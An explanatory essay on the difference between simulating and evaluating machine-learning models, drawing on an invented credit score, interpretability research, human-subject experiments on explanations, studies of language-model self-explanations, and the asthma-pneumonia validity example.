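# Evaluating a machine-learning model versus simulating it

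## The difference between running a model and judging it

Simulating a machine-learning model means working out what it will output for a given input, in one's head or with pencil and paper. Evaluating it means judging whether the basis for its decisions is valid and whether anyone should make decisions on that basis. A person may be able to do one but not the other. For example, a loan officer may be able to predict every answer a scoring rule will give without knowing whether the rule is good.

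The distinction between simulating a model and evaluating it comes from Selbst and Barocas (2018). In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, they wrote that being able to simulate a model is not enough: "we want to be able to evaluate it". They were responding to a widespread hope that a clear enough description of a model will let people tell whether its decisions are justified. According to Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explaining automated decisions aims to let the people concerned make that assessment.

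### Models, training and test accuracy

A model is a rule that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction or a score. For a loan, the features might be the applicant's income, time in their current job and number of missed payments.

Programmers write most software rules by hand. In machine learning, a procedure called training finds the rule instead, using a large set of past cases with known outcomes. For example, a lender might have records of 10,000 old loans, each listing the borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid. The training procedure tries different weights for the features and keeps the ones whose predictions best match what happened.

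Somebody has to choose the target variable, which is the quantity the model predicts. In lending, it is often a stand-in for what the lender cares about. As Selbst and Barocas point out, a lender that wants to avoid losses may train a model to predict the likelihood of default, while a lender seeking profit may train it to predict expected profit per applicant. The two lenders could get different rules from the same records.

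To check the model, the lender leaves some of the old loans out of training, say 2,000 of the 10,000. Test accuracy is the share of these that the trained model gets right. The lender tests on separate loans because a model can fit its training cases partly by learning coincidences that will not recur. Good test accuracy is evidence that the patterns the model learned hold in other loans of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about next year's applicants. Selbst and Barocas remark that practitioners know this and still treat such tests as the main way to justify using a model.

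### An invented credit score

Statistical credit scoring has traditionally worked by points: the lender gives each fact about the applicant a point value, adds up the values and decides by the total. Here is an invented score of that type. Every applicant starts with 600 points. The lender subtracts 40 for each missed payment in the last year, adds 5 for each year at the current address, and adds 30 if the applicant uses a browser that did not come with the computer. Anyone with 620 points or more gets the loan. As a formula:

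score = 600 − 40*m* + 5*y* + 30*b*

where *m* is the number of missed payments, *y* the number of years at the address, and *b* is 1 for an installed browser and 0 for the one that came with the machine. Suppose that the point values came out of training on past loans. The cutoff of 620 did not; the lender picked it, and a different lender might send everyone near the line to a human loan officer.

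An applicant with one missed payment and seven years at the same address scores 600 − 40 + 35 = 595 when using the browser that came with the computer, and the lender refuses. The same applicant, otherwise unchanged, scores 625 when using a browser installed separately, and the lender approves.

By trying different inputs in the formula, a reader can also work out that the browser is worth as much as six years at an address and offsets three quarters of a missed payment. Without the browser, an applicant needs four years at the address to get a loan with a clean record, twelve after one missed payment, and twenty after two. With the browser, the requirements fall to zero, six, and fourteen years. All of this is correct, but none of it explains why the browser earns 30 points, and the formula would look the same if the browser pattern were a fluke of the lender's old records.

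The browser example has some basis in evidence. Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015) reported that Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells recruitment software, analyzed about 50,000 people who took its online job assessment and then got jobs. Those who took it on a browser they had to install, such as Firefox or Chrome, stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer, and they also performed better.

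Lending has comparable cases. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a study of the online retailer Wayfair's customers in Germany. People with paid email accounts defaulted least, and people who ordered late in the day defaulted more. Customers whose email address contained their name also defaulted less. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) cites earlier work in which models using device type, operating system and email domain predicted as well as credit bureau scores.

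### What the rules are, why, and whether they are justified

Selbst and Barocas separate three questions that people tend to ask together: what the rules are, why these are the rules, and whether they are justified.

The formula gives all the rules for the invented score, so a person needs nothing else to simulate it. Selbst and Barocas call the ability to simulate a "remarkably flat and functional" kind of understanding, though they also think any richer kind has to include it.

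Explaining why these are the rules is harder. Part of the explanation is whatever makes people who install browsers repay more often, if they do. The rest is the developers' choices: they decided to record the browser, they chose the target variable, and they may have tried other features and dropped them. A formula doesn't show these choices, which is why Selbst and Barocas want developers to document them.

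Whether the rules are justified also depends on two separate judgments. The first is whether a relationship is valid, meaning that it holds for the outcome of interest, among the people the lender will score and under the conditions in which the lender will use the score. Those conditions matter here because applicants who learn that a certain browser earns 30 points can install it in a few minutes without becoming any better able to repay a loan, so a pattern that was real in the old records could fade. The second is whether the relationship is acceptable, meaning that it is morally and legally permissible to base decisions about people on it, even if it is valid.

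Cornerstone's browser finding shows how the two judgments can differ. Michael Housman, the company's chief analytics officer, told a reporter that its clients did not consider browser choice when hiring, because it would seem too intrusive. A larger sample or a stronger correlation would not have answered that objection, which does not depend on whether browser choice predicts anything.

### Four obstacles

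People use words like "opaque" and "black box" for several different problems with understanding an algorithm. Selbst and Barocas, adapting a list by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguish secrecy, lack of expertise, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. Each has its own remedy, which may not help with the others.

The most familiar complaint is secrecy. People may not know that anyone is scoring them, or may know but be unable to find out how. Firms withhold the details to protect a trade secret, or because applicants who knew the rule could game it. For example, *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) notes that the three large American credit bureaus each have a proprietary credit score and that scoring models are not public. The same complaint would arise without machine learning if a bank rejected applicants using a secret handwritten checklist, and the bank could answer it by disclosing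 the checklist. The invented score is not secret, because the formula above is all of it.

Disclosure may still be of little use to people who lack the expertise to understand it. If a company publishes its source code, a person who can't program learns almost nothing from it, and even someone with some training in programming may not understand it. They can learn the necessary skills or find an expert. Understanding the invented score requires only addition and subtraction.

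A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Even an expert who has the complete model cannot follow them. Selbst and Barocas illustrate the problem on a small scale with a real credit-scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Between six months and about a year and a half they received 30, over the next two years they received 27, and they could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A person could keep track of one such feature with some effort, but nobody could keep track of hundreds when the points for each depended on the values of several others. In the invented score, by contrast, there are only three features, and each year at the address adds 5 points whatever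 else is true of the applicant.

In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that complexity does less harm than people suppose. He observed that one can always put what-if questions to a complex model, such as whether the answer would have been different with another $1,000 of income, so complexity only prevents an overall understanding of the model. That is true, but it is a serious loss for a person who wants to judge the rule rather than one result, because they need to know how it treats people in general. In an inscrutable model, the effect of $1,000 for one applicant may not predict its effect for the next.

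Taylor's example is also odd for a reason unrelated to the length of the table of points. It is unclear why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who has stayed for three years. Selbst and Barocas call this nonintuitiveness. The rule is clear, but no one can give a sensible reason for the relationship it rests on, and people cannot even begin to reason about that relationship intuitively. They avoided "unintuitive", which to them suggests a result that people do not expect but grasp easily once it is explained, and "counterintuitive", which suggests the opposite of what people expect.

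The invented score has only this one of the four obstacles, and only in its use of the browser. Everyone can see why missed payments last year bear on a loan this year. Years at an address are a bit less obvious, but a lender might take them as a sign of a settled life. There is no comparable explanation for the browser. Housman's theory about the Cornerstone data was that a person who bothers to install a browser is an informed consumer who makes active choices. But that was a guess about call-center and sales staff, and Housman said the company's research had found nothing to suggest causality. Applying it to borrowers would require a further guess. The applicant with 595 points therefore knows exactly what went wrong but has no way to tell whether it should have counted.

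Felten's post gives an example similar to the browser one, in which a lender considers the color of people's socks because unimpeachable studies show that sock color correlates with default even after controlling for other factors. Felten wrote that in such a case the world is hard to explain, not the algorithm. Felten lists four problems of explanation, which are confidentiality, complexity, unreasonableness and injustice. The first three correspond to secrecy, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness in Selbst and Barocas. Injustice has no counterpart among their four obstacles because they treat it as part of the question of whether the rules are justified, which arises even when nothing prevents people from understanding the rules.

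A reader of the post asked whether injustice is an explanation problem at all. Felten replied that people who demand an explanation often want a justification instead, a reason why the outcome is right. A judge asked to explain a sentence, for example, will justify it. With an algorithm, it is easier to separate how a result came about from whether anyone can defend it.

### Two ways to get a description

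Inscrutability is the obstacle on which computer scientists have made the most headway, and they have gone about it in two ways.

One approach is to build a simpler model from the start. Developers can limit the number of features, choose a training method that produces a short list of nested if-then rules, or make the training procedure trade some accuracy for simplicity. They can also require each feature to push the score in only one direction, which would have ruled out Taylor's table of address points. Lenders have worked within such limits for decades, partly because American law requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. Many practitioners believe that simplifying a model makes it less accurate, but Selbst and Barocas note that researchers have criticized the comparisons behind this belief for lacking a rigorous definition of interpretability.

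The other way is to leave the complex model as it is and use a separate method to generate an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Some methods build a simple model that imitates the complex one as closely as possible. Others explain a single decision by changing each feature in turn, holding the rest fixed, and reporting which changes made the most difference. This second type of explanation applies only to that decision, but people tend to mistake it for a general rule. It also works badly when many features each contribute a little, because the list of reasons becomes as hard to understand as the model.

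Suppose, though, that a lender manages to reduce a model with thousands of features to the invented score without losing any accuracy. The applicant with one missed payment and seven years at the same address can now see that the browser determined the outcome. It is still unclear why the browser earns 30 points and whether a lender should refuse a loan because of it.

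## What simulating a model involves, and whether it helps people find faults

The applicant with 595 points can work through the invented score in a few seconds. Many people who favor simple models hope that anyone who can do this will also notice when a model goes wrong. Experiments with several thousand people have produced less encouraging results than one might expect. A precise definition of simulating a model helps in reading these experiments, because people also use words like "transparent" and "interpretable" for other things.

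### Simulating a model, explaining its parts, understanding its training

Selbst and Barocas took the idea of simulation from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Parameters are the numbers that training sets, such as the 40 points for a missed payment.

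Nobody has defined exactly what counts as a reasonable time. Lipton didn't think this mattered much, because human capacity is so limited that the possible answers differ by only several orders of magnitude. A model with a billion parameters is too large for a person to simulate under any of these definitions.

The definition applies to individual models, not to types of model. People often call linear models and decision trees interpretable. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and a decision tree leads through a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer. Lipton objected that a linear model with a huge number of features, or a very deep tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

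Trees also complicate the definition. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions per applicant can have 1,024 endings. A clerk could follow one applicant through it in a minute without ever understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggested that there may be two versions of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output.

Lipton distinguished simulatability from decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. A model can have one property without the other. If a lender published the invented score but labeled its features *x*, *y* and *z*, anyone could still do the sum, but no one could tell what the 40 points were for. A linear model with 5,000 clearly named features would be decomposable but far too long to work through.

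Even a clearly named weight can be misleading. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If people at high risk get vaccinated more often and the model has no other features that identify them, vaccination will look harmful. The 30 points for an installed browser could likewise shrink or turn negative if the lender added the applicant's income to the score.

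Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's third notion, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data no one has seen. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee. A lender with such a proof would know that training had found the best-fitting weights for its old loans, but would learn nothing about why browsers earn points. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

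Researchers still sort models this way. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They classed decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and a method that looks up the most similar past cases as algorithmically transparent. They did not test any of this on people. Because judgments of interpretability are subjective and hard to compare between kinds of model, they measured structure instead, such as the size of a tree or the number of features with a nonzero weight. These are easy to count, but counting them cannot show whether a smaller tree helps the person using it.

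### Complete and partial simulation

A person can also simulate part of a model. In complete simulation, as Selbst and Barocas define it, a person can work out the correct output for any combination of inputs. In partial simulation, they know only how some of the inputs affect the output. For example, a loan officer can partially simulate the invented score if they remember only that each missed payment lowers the score by 40 points.

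Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that make a model easier or harder to simulate: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality.

In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. Each year at an address adds 5 points to the invented score, whether it is the second year or the twentieth. A person who knows this can partially simulate the model for that feature, and complete simulation requires only one such fact per feature plus the starting value of 600. If instead the first year added 5 points and each further year doubled the points from this feature, the rule would still fit in one sentence, but few people would guess that ten years added 2,560 points.

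Monotonicity, a weaker property, means that the output never changes direction as an input rises, though the size of the steps may vary. This is often enough for partial simulation, since an applicant can be sure that one more missed payment will never help. Taylor's table of address points was not monotonic, since the points fell before they rose again. Anyone with the table can simulate it completely by looking up the right row, but an applicant without it cannot predict whether staying another year will help.

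In a continuous model, a small change in an input produces only a small change in the output. The lender's final decision in the invented example is not continuous. For an applicant with a clean record and the browser that came with the computer, the fourth year at an address raises the score from 615 to 620 and turns a refusal into a loan, while the third and fifth years do not change the decision. People can easily remember one jump at a known cutoff. But if a model has hundreds of jumps in arbitrary places, one applicant's result is a poor guide to the result for a nearly identical applicant.

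Dimensionality is the number of variables in the model. People can picture a relationship in two or three dimensions but not in more. A large number of features makes complete simulation impossible. Nobody can add up the effects of 200 features in their head, but if each feature acts separately, a person can still say how much a missed payment changes the prediction. Partial simulation also fails once features interact, because the effect of a missed payment then depends on everything else about the applicant. The number of pairs that could interact rises from 3 with three features to 19,900 with 200.

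### Pricing apartments with a model's help

When a model's output is a number, researchers can measure how well a person simulates it by how far off the person's guess is. Let *m* be the model's output (in the invented score, *m* was the number of missed payments) and *u* the person's guess at that output. The simulation error is then

|*m* − *u*|

If a model prices an apartment at $1.2 million and a person expected it to give $1 million, the simulation error is $200,000.

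*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that used this measure, with 3,800 people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with a model to help.

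Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and rooms in total, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One version of the model used all eight. The other used only two:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the model's coefficients, which are the numbers it multiplies each feature by, while others saw only its prices. The first experiment had four groups, because the model used either two features or eight and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to agree, and their prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment but one. For that apartment, the researchers compared only visible with hidden coefficients. The model's advice was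 equally good in every group, so any difference in behavior came from how the model looked.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments and learned the real sale price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

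The first ten of these apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overvalued them because it took no account of that ratio. One was a real apartment of 750 square feet with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. (For a one-bathroom apartment of the same size in the practice round, the model was off by only $9,000.) The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

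$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would come out at $816,000.

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients simulated their model most accurately, by a wide margin (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The t value is the difference between groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the presentation of the model had no effect. People who saw eight coefficients had the largest simulation error of any group, including those who saw no coefficients.

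On the ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it would have helped them. The group with two visible coefficients followed it no more closely than the group with eight hidden ones (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5), although its members reported slightly more confidence in the model.

People who could see the coefficients corrected the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003, where F is a related statistic for comparing groups). The result was less clear for the two-bathroom apartment. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but people who saw the coefficients ended up further from the real sale price. Participants who had no model did better on this apartment than those who had one.

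Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the experiment. The table gives the result for the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms each time.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | People corrected the model less (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | People corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
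| 4, no note | about 400 | People did not guess the model's price | People corrected the model less (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with note | about 400 | A note pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The second experiment checked whether New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. It used prices near the American median, and the group with two visible coefficients again simulated the model best (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001). People who saw coefficients were again worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

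In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. Then they saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's figure as a share of the original gap:

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the first estimate and *u*₂ is the revised one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between people with two visible coefficients and people with eight hidden ones (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). People who saw the coefficients had previously been worse at correcting the model's errors, but now they did about as well as everyone else.

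The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because of a result from a pilot study, in which participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who could see the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the prediction they had not yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspected that these people had absorbed the $350,000 and the $1,000 from earlier apartments and were using them in their own estimates. If so, learning to simulate the model had moved their own judgment closer to its predictions, which would make its mistakes harder to notice.

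The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. It included the apartment with three bathrooms and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. Half the participants saw a note in red warning that these apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the note, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model on both apartments (t(393) = −3.65 and t(395) = −3.51, both p < 0.001). With the note, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference on either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

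Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations. One is information overload, since people who are busy with coefficients may overlook the odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to estimate closer to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula correctly guessed that the model would give a very high price, and that guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who could not see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower. But anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's price.

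The participants were members of the public working with one linear model in one neighborhood. Professional appraisers might have noticed the extra bathrooms without a note. The researchers also acknowledged that some people may have distrusted a model that used only two of the eight facts they were shown.

The participants were asked to price apartments, not to judge whether $350,000 per bathroom was a sensible rule. The researchers did judge the rule, by reading the coefficients. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms if nothing else changed, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They noted that this would have been harder with a black-box model. So the formula helped the researchers find the model's weak points, even though it hindered people who were pricing apartments. But the researchers also needed to know that a third bathroom adds little to the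 value of a one-bedroom apartment, which is not in the formula.

### Spotting a defective model

In a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people tried to identify defective models using feature attributions, which are post-hoc explanations that give each feature a share of the credit for an output. The participants relied mainly on the models' predictions, even when they had attributions.

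Looking at the predictions is sensible if the defect produces visibly wrong answers. It won't catch a model that gives the right answers for a bad reason, which is when an explanation would be most useful. A common defect of this kind is reliance on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on the training cases but has no real connection with the outcome.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) distinguished confirming a suspicion from discovering a problem. Researchers have often used post-hoc explanations successfully to show that a model relies on a spurious signal they already knew about or suspected. The same methods seem less effective when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose most people with installed browsers in the lender's old records had come through a partner website that turned away risky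 borrowers. An auditor who had heard about the website could check how much weight the model gave the browser, but an auditor who hadn't would have no particular reason to single out the browser when reading explanations that covered hundreds of features.

A defect can also come from the way developers prepare the data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a task, based on work by Kaur and colleagues (2020), in which a person has to say whether a model's training data contained a systematic error. In one version, someone has replaced a feature's missing values with its average. A lender that did this with income would treat everyone who left the question blank as an average earner, and the model's predictions could shift toward the middle.

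Finding such an error is a different task from simulation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues classify predicting a model's output, and predicting whether the output will rise when a feature rises, as questions about a single case. Whether the training data contain an error is a question about the model as a whole. For each task, they check whether the explanation contains enough information to be worth testing on people by training a second program to find the answer from it. They warn that people may still do worse than the program, because it lacks human cognitive biases. In the apartment experiments, for example, many participants missed the problem even though the two-feature formula and the facts about each apartment were enough to reveal it.

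### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

Simulation tasks are popular with researchers partly because they are easy to run and score. A researcher can show people explanations, ask them to predict a system's output, and conclude that the best explanations are those that lead to the most correct predictions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such results carry over to real decisions.

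In one study, people looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI system also answered, and the researchers made it wrong a quarter of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four other plates it had classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognized, so that people could apply a general rule about fatty foods.

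In one online experiment, with 183 people in the final analysis, participants knew the true fat content and predicted the system's answer. In the other, participants made their own decision about the fat, with a recommendation from the system. Those predicting the system's answer preferred and trusted the similar plates more, while those making their own decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. But the people making their own decision were better at recognizing the system's errors when they saw the similar plates. In one example, the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could discover by comparing the photographs.

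The first experiment alone would therefore have misled a researcher about which explanations people prefer when making real decisions, and choosing the kind those people preferred would have made errors harder to catch. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that attention was the reason. People have to study a system's explanations to predict what it will do, but they can ignore them when making a decision, and they tend to avoid mental effort when they can. Success at simulating a system is therefore weak evidence that people will make good decisions with it, although the experiment compared only two styles of explanation on one topic and doesn't show that the two never go together.

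Trust is also a poor guide to whether an explanation reveals a model's faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Language models that explain themselves

Nobody can step through the calculations of a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. But a language model can write an explanation of its answer, and that explanation may let a reader predict its answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) called this counterfactual simulatability. An explanation can allow these predictions without reflecting the model's actual computation.

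Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. To measure how reliable such expectations are, Chen and colleagues generated related questions for each explanation and set aside those for which the explanation implied no answer. They defined an explanation's precision as the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. They defined its generality as one minus the average similarity of those questions to each other. An explanation that allows predictions only about nearly identical questions therefore has low generality.

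Precision measures only how well an explanation helps people simulate the model. If the model does say that penguins can fly, its explanation gets a perfect score, even though both the explanation and the answer are false. A sensible explanation can also fail to predict the model's answers. GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 said no.

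On yes-or-no questions that took several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Whether a model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logical they seemed. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), though different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other (0.388). So readers could not tell from how plausible an explanation seemed how well it would help them predict the model. These were the leading models of 2023, and newer ones may do better.

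Predicting longer texts is harder because there are so many possible outputs. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, used a program to break each explanation into small pieces of information, then checked how many appeared in the model's next output. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of another article should include that article's key event. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical figures are less certain because, according to human checkers, the program broke down only 57 percent of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96 percent for news.

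High precision alone does not prove that an explanation helped, since a reader might have guessed the answer without it. More recent studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from its original answer alone and then from that answer and its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

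Participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that the reader could apply directly to the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

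Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the most favorable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases described people, and the model answered questions such as whether an employee would leave the company soon, whether a patient had heart disease, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The two cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. A predictor saw the model's answer to the first case and had to predict its answer to the second, once with the model's explanation and once without.

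Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 85 percent with them, the explanations have removed a quarter of the errors, for a score of 0.25. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behavior that an outside observer lacks.

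However, the predictors in this study were five language models, and people may benefit much less from explanations. When Hong and Roth gave their test to language models, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, compared with 2 points for the human participants. Mayne and colleagues' positive result is therefore better evidence that the explanations contain the information than that a loan officer would use it.

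Some explanations were also worse than none. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues list, 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and its explanation was that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

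In the income task, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, and changing their occupation made it about 1.25 times as likely. Changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. The concealed social bias that the previous example might suggest was not the usual pattern. Mayne and colleagues concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task.

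## Whether the relationships are valid

Someone who can read a model still has to check whether its relationships will hold where it is meant to be used. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) took their definition of validity from the social sciences, where a valid model closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. They added that the model's accuracy must be acceptable in real use as well as in training.

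Held-out cases, such as the 2,000 loans the lender kept back, only partly test whether the relationships are valid, because they come from the same records as the training cases and share any peculiarities in how those records were created. A medical study from the 1990s is the standard example of the harm this can do.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the project.

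Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the records did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well.

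The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending pregnant women home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and correct it.

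Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. This model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can view each one on a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of the less readable methods they compared it with. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Two more curves looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to protect patients, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

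### How a dangerous condition can look protective

Some invented numbers show how the pattern arises. Take 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| With asthma | All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 200 | 6 | 3% |
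| Without asthma | Ordinary | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Without asthma | All | 1,000 | 106 | 10.6% |

In intensive care, 5 percent of the asthmatics and 3 percent of the other patients die. In ordinary care, 25 percent of the asthmatics and 12.5 percent of the others die. The asthmatics die more often in both settings but less often overall, because 90 percent of them get intensive care and only 20 percent of the others do. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

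A model trained on data that records asthma but not the care patients received will predict a 7 percent risk of death for asthmatics and 10.6 percent for everyone else. If a hospital then stops giving asthmatics intensive care, deaths among them will rise from 70 to 250 per 1,000, because their lower risk depended on that care.

Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem. Those patients were treated at the same hospitals, so about 7 percent of the asthmatics among them also died, and a larger test set would only estimate that rate more precisely. A model that predicts 7 percent will therefore score much better than one that predicts 25 percent, even though 25 percent is the figure a hospital needs when deciding whether ordinary care is enough.

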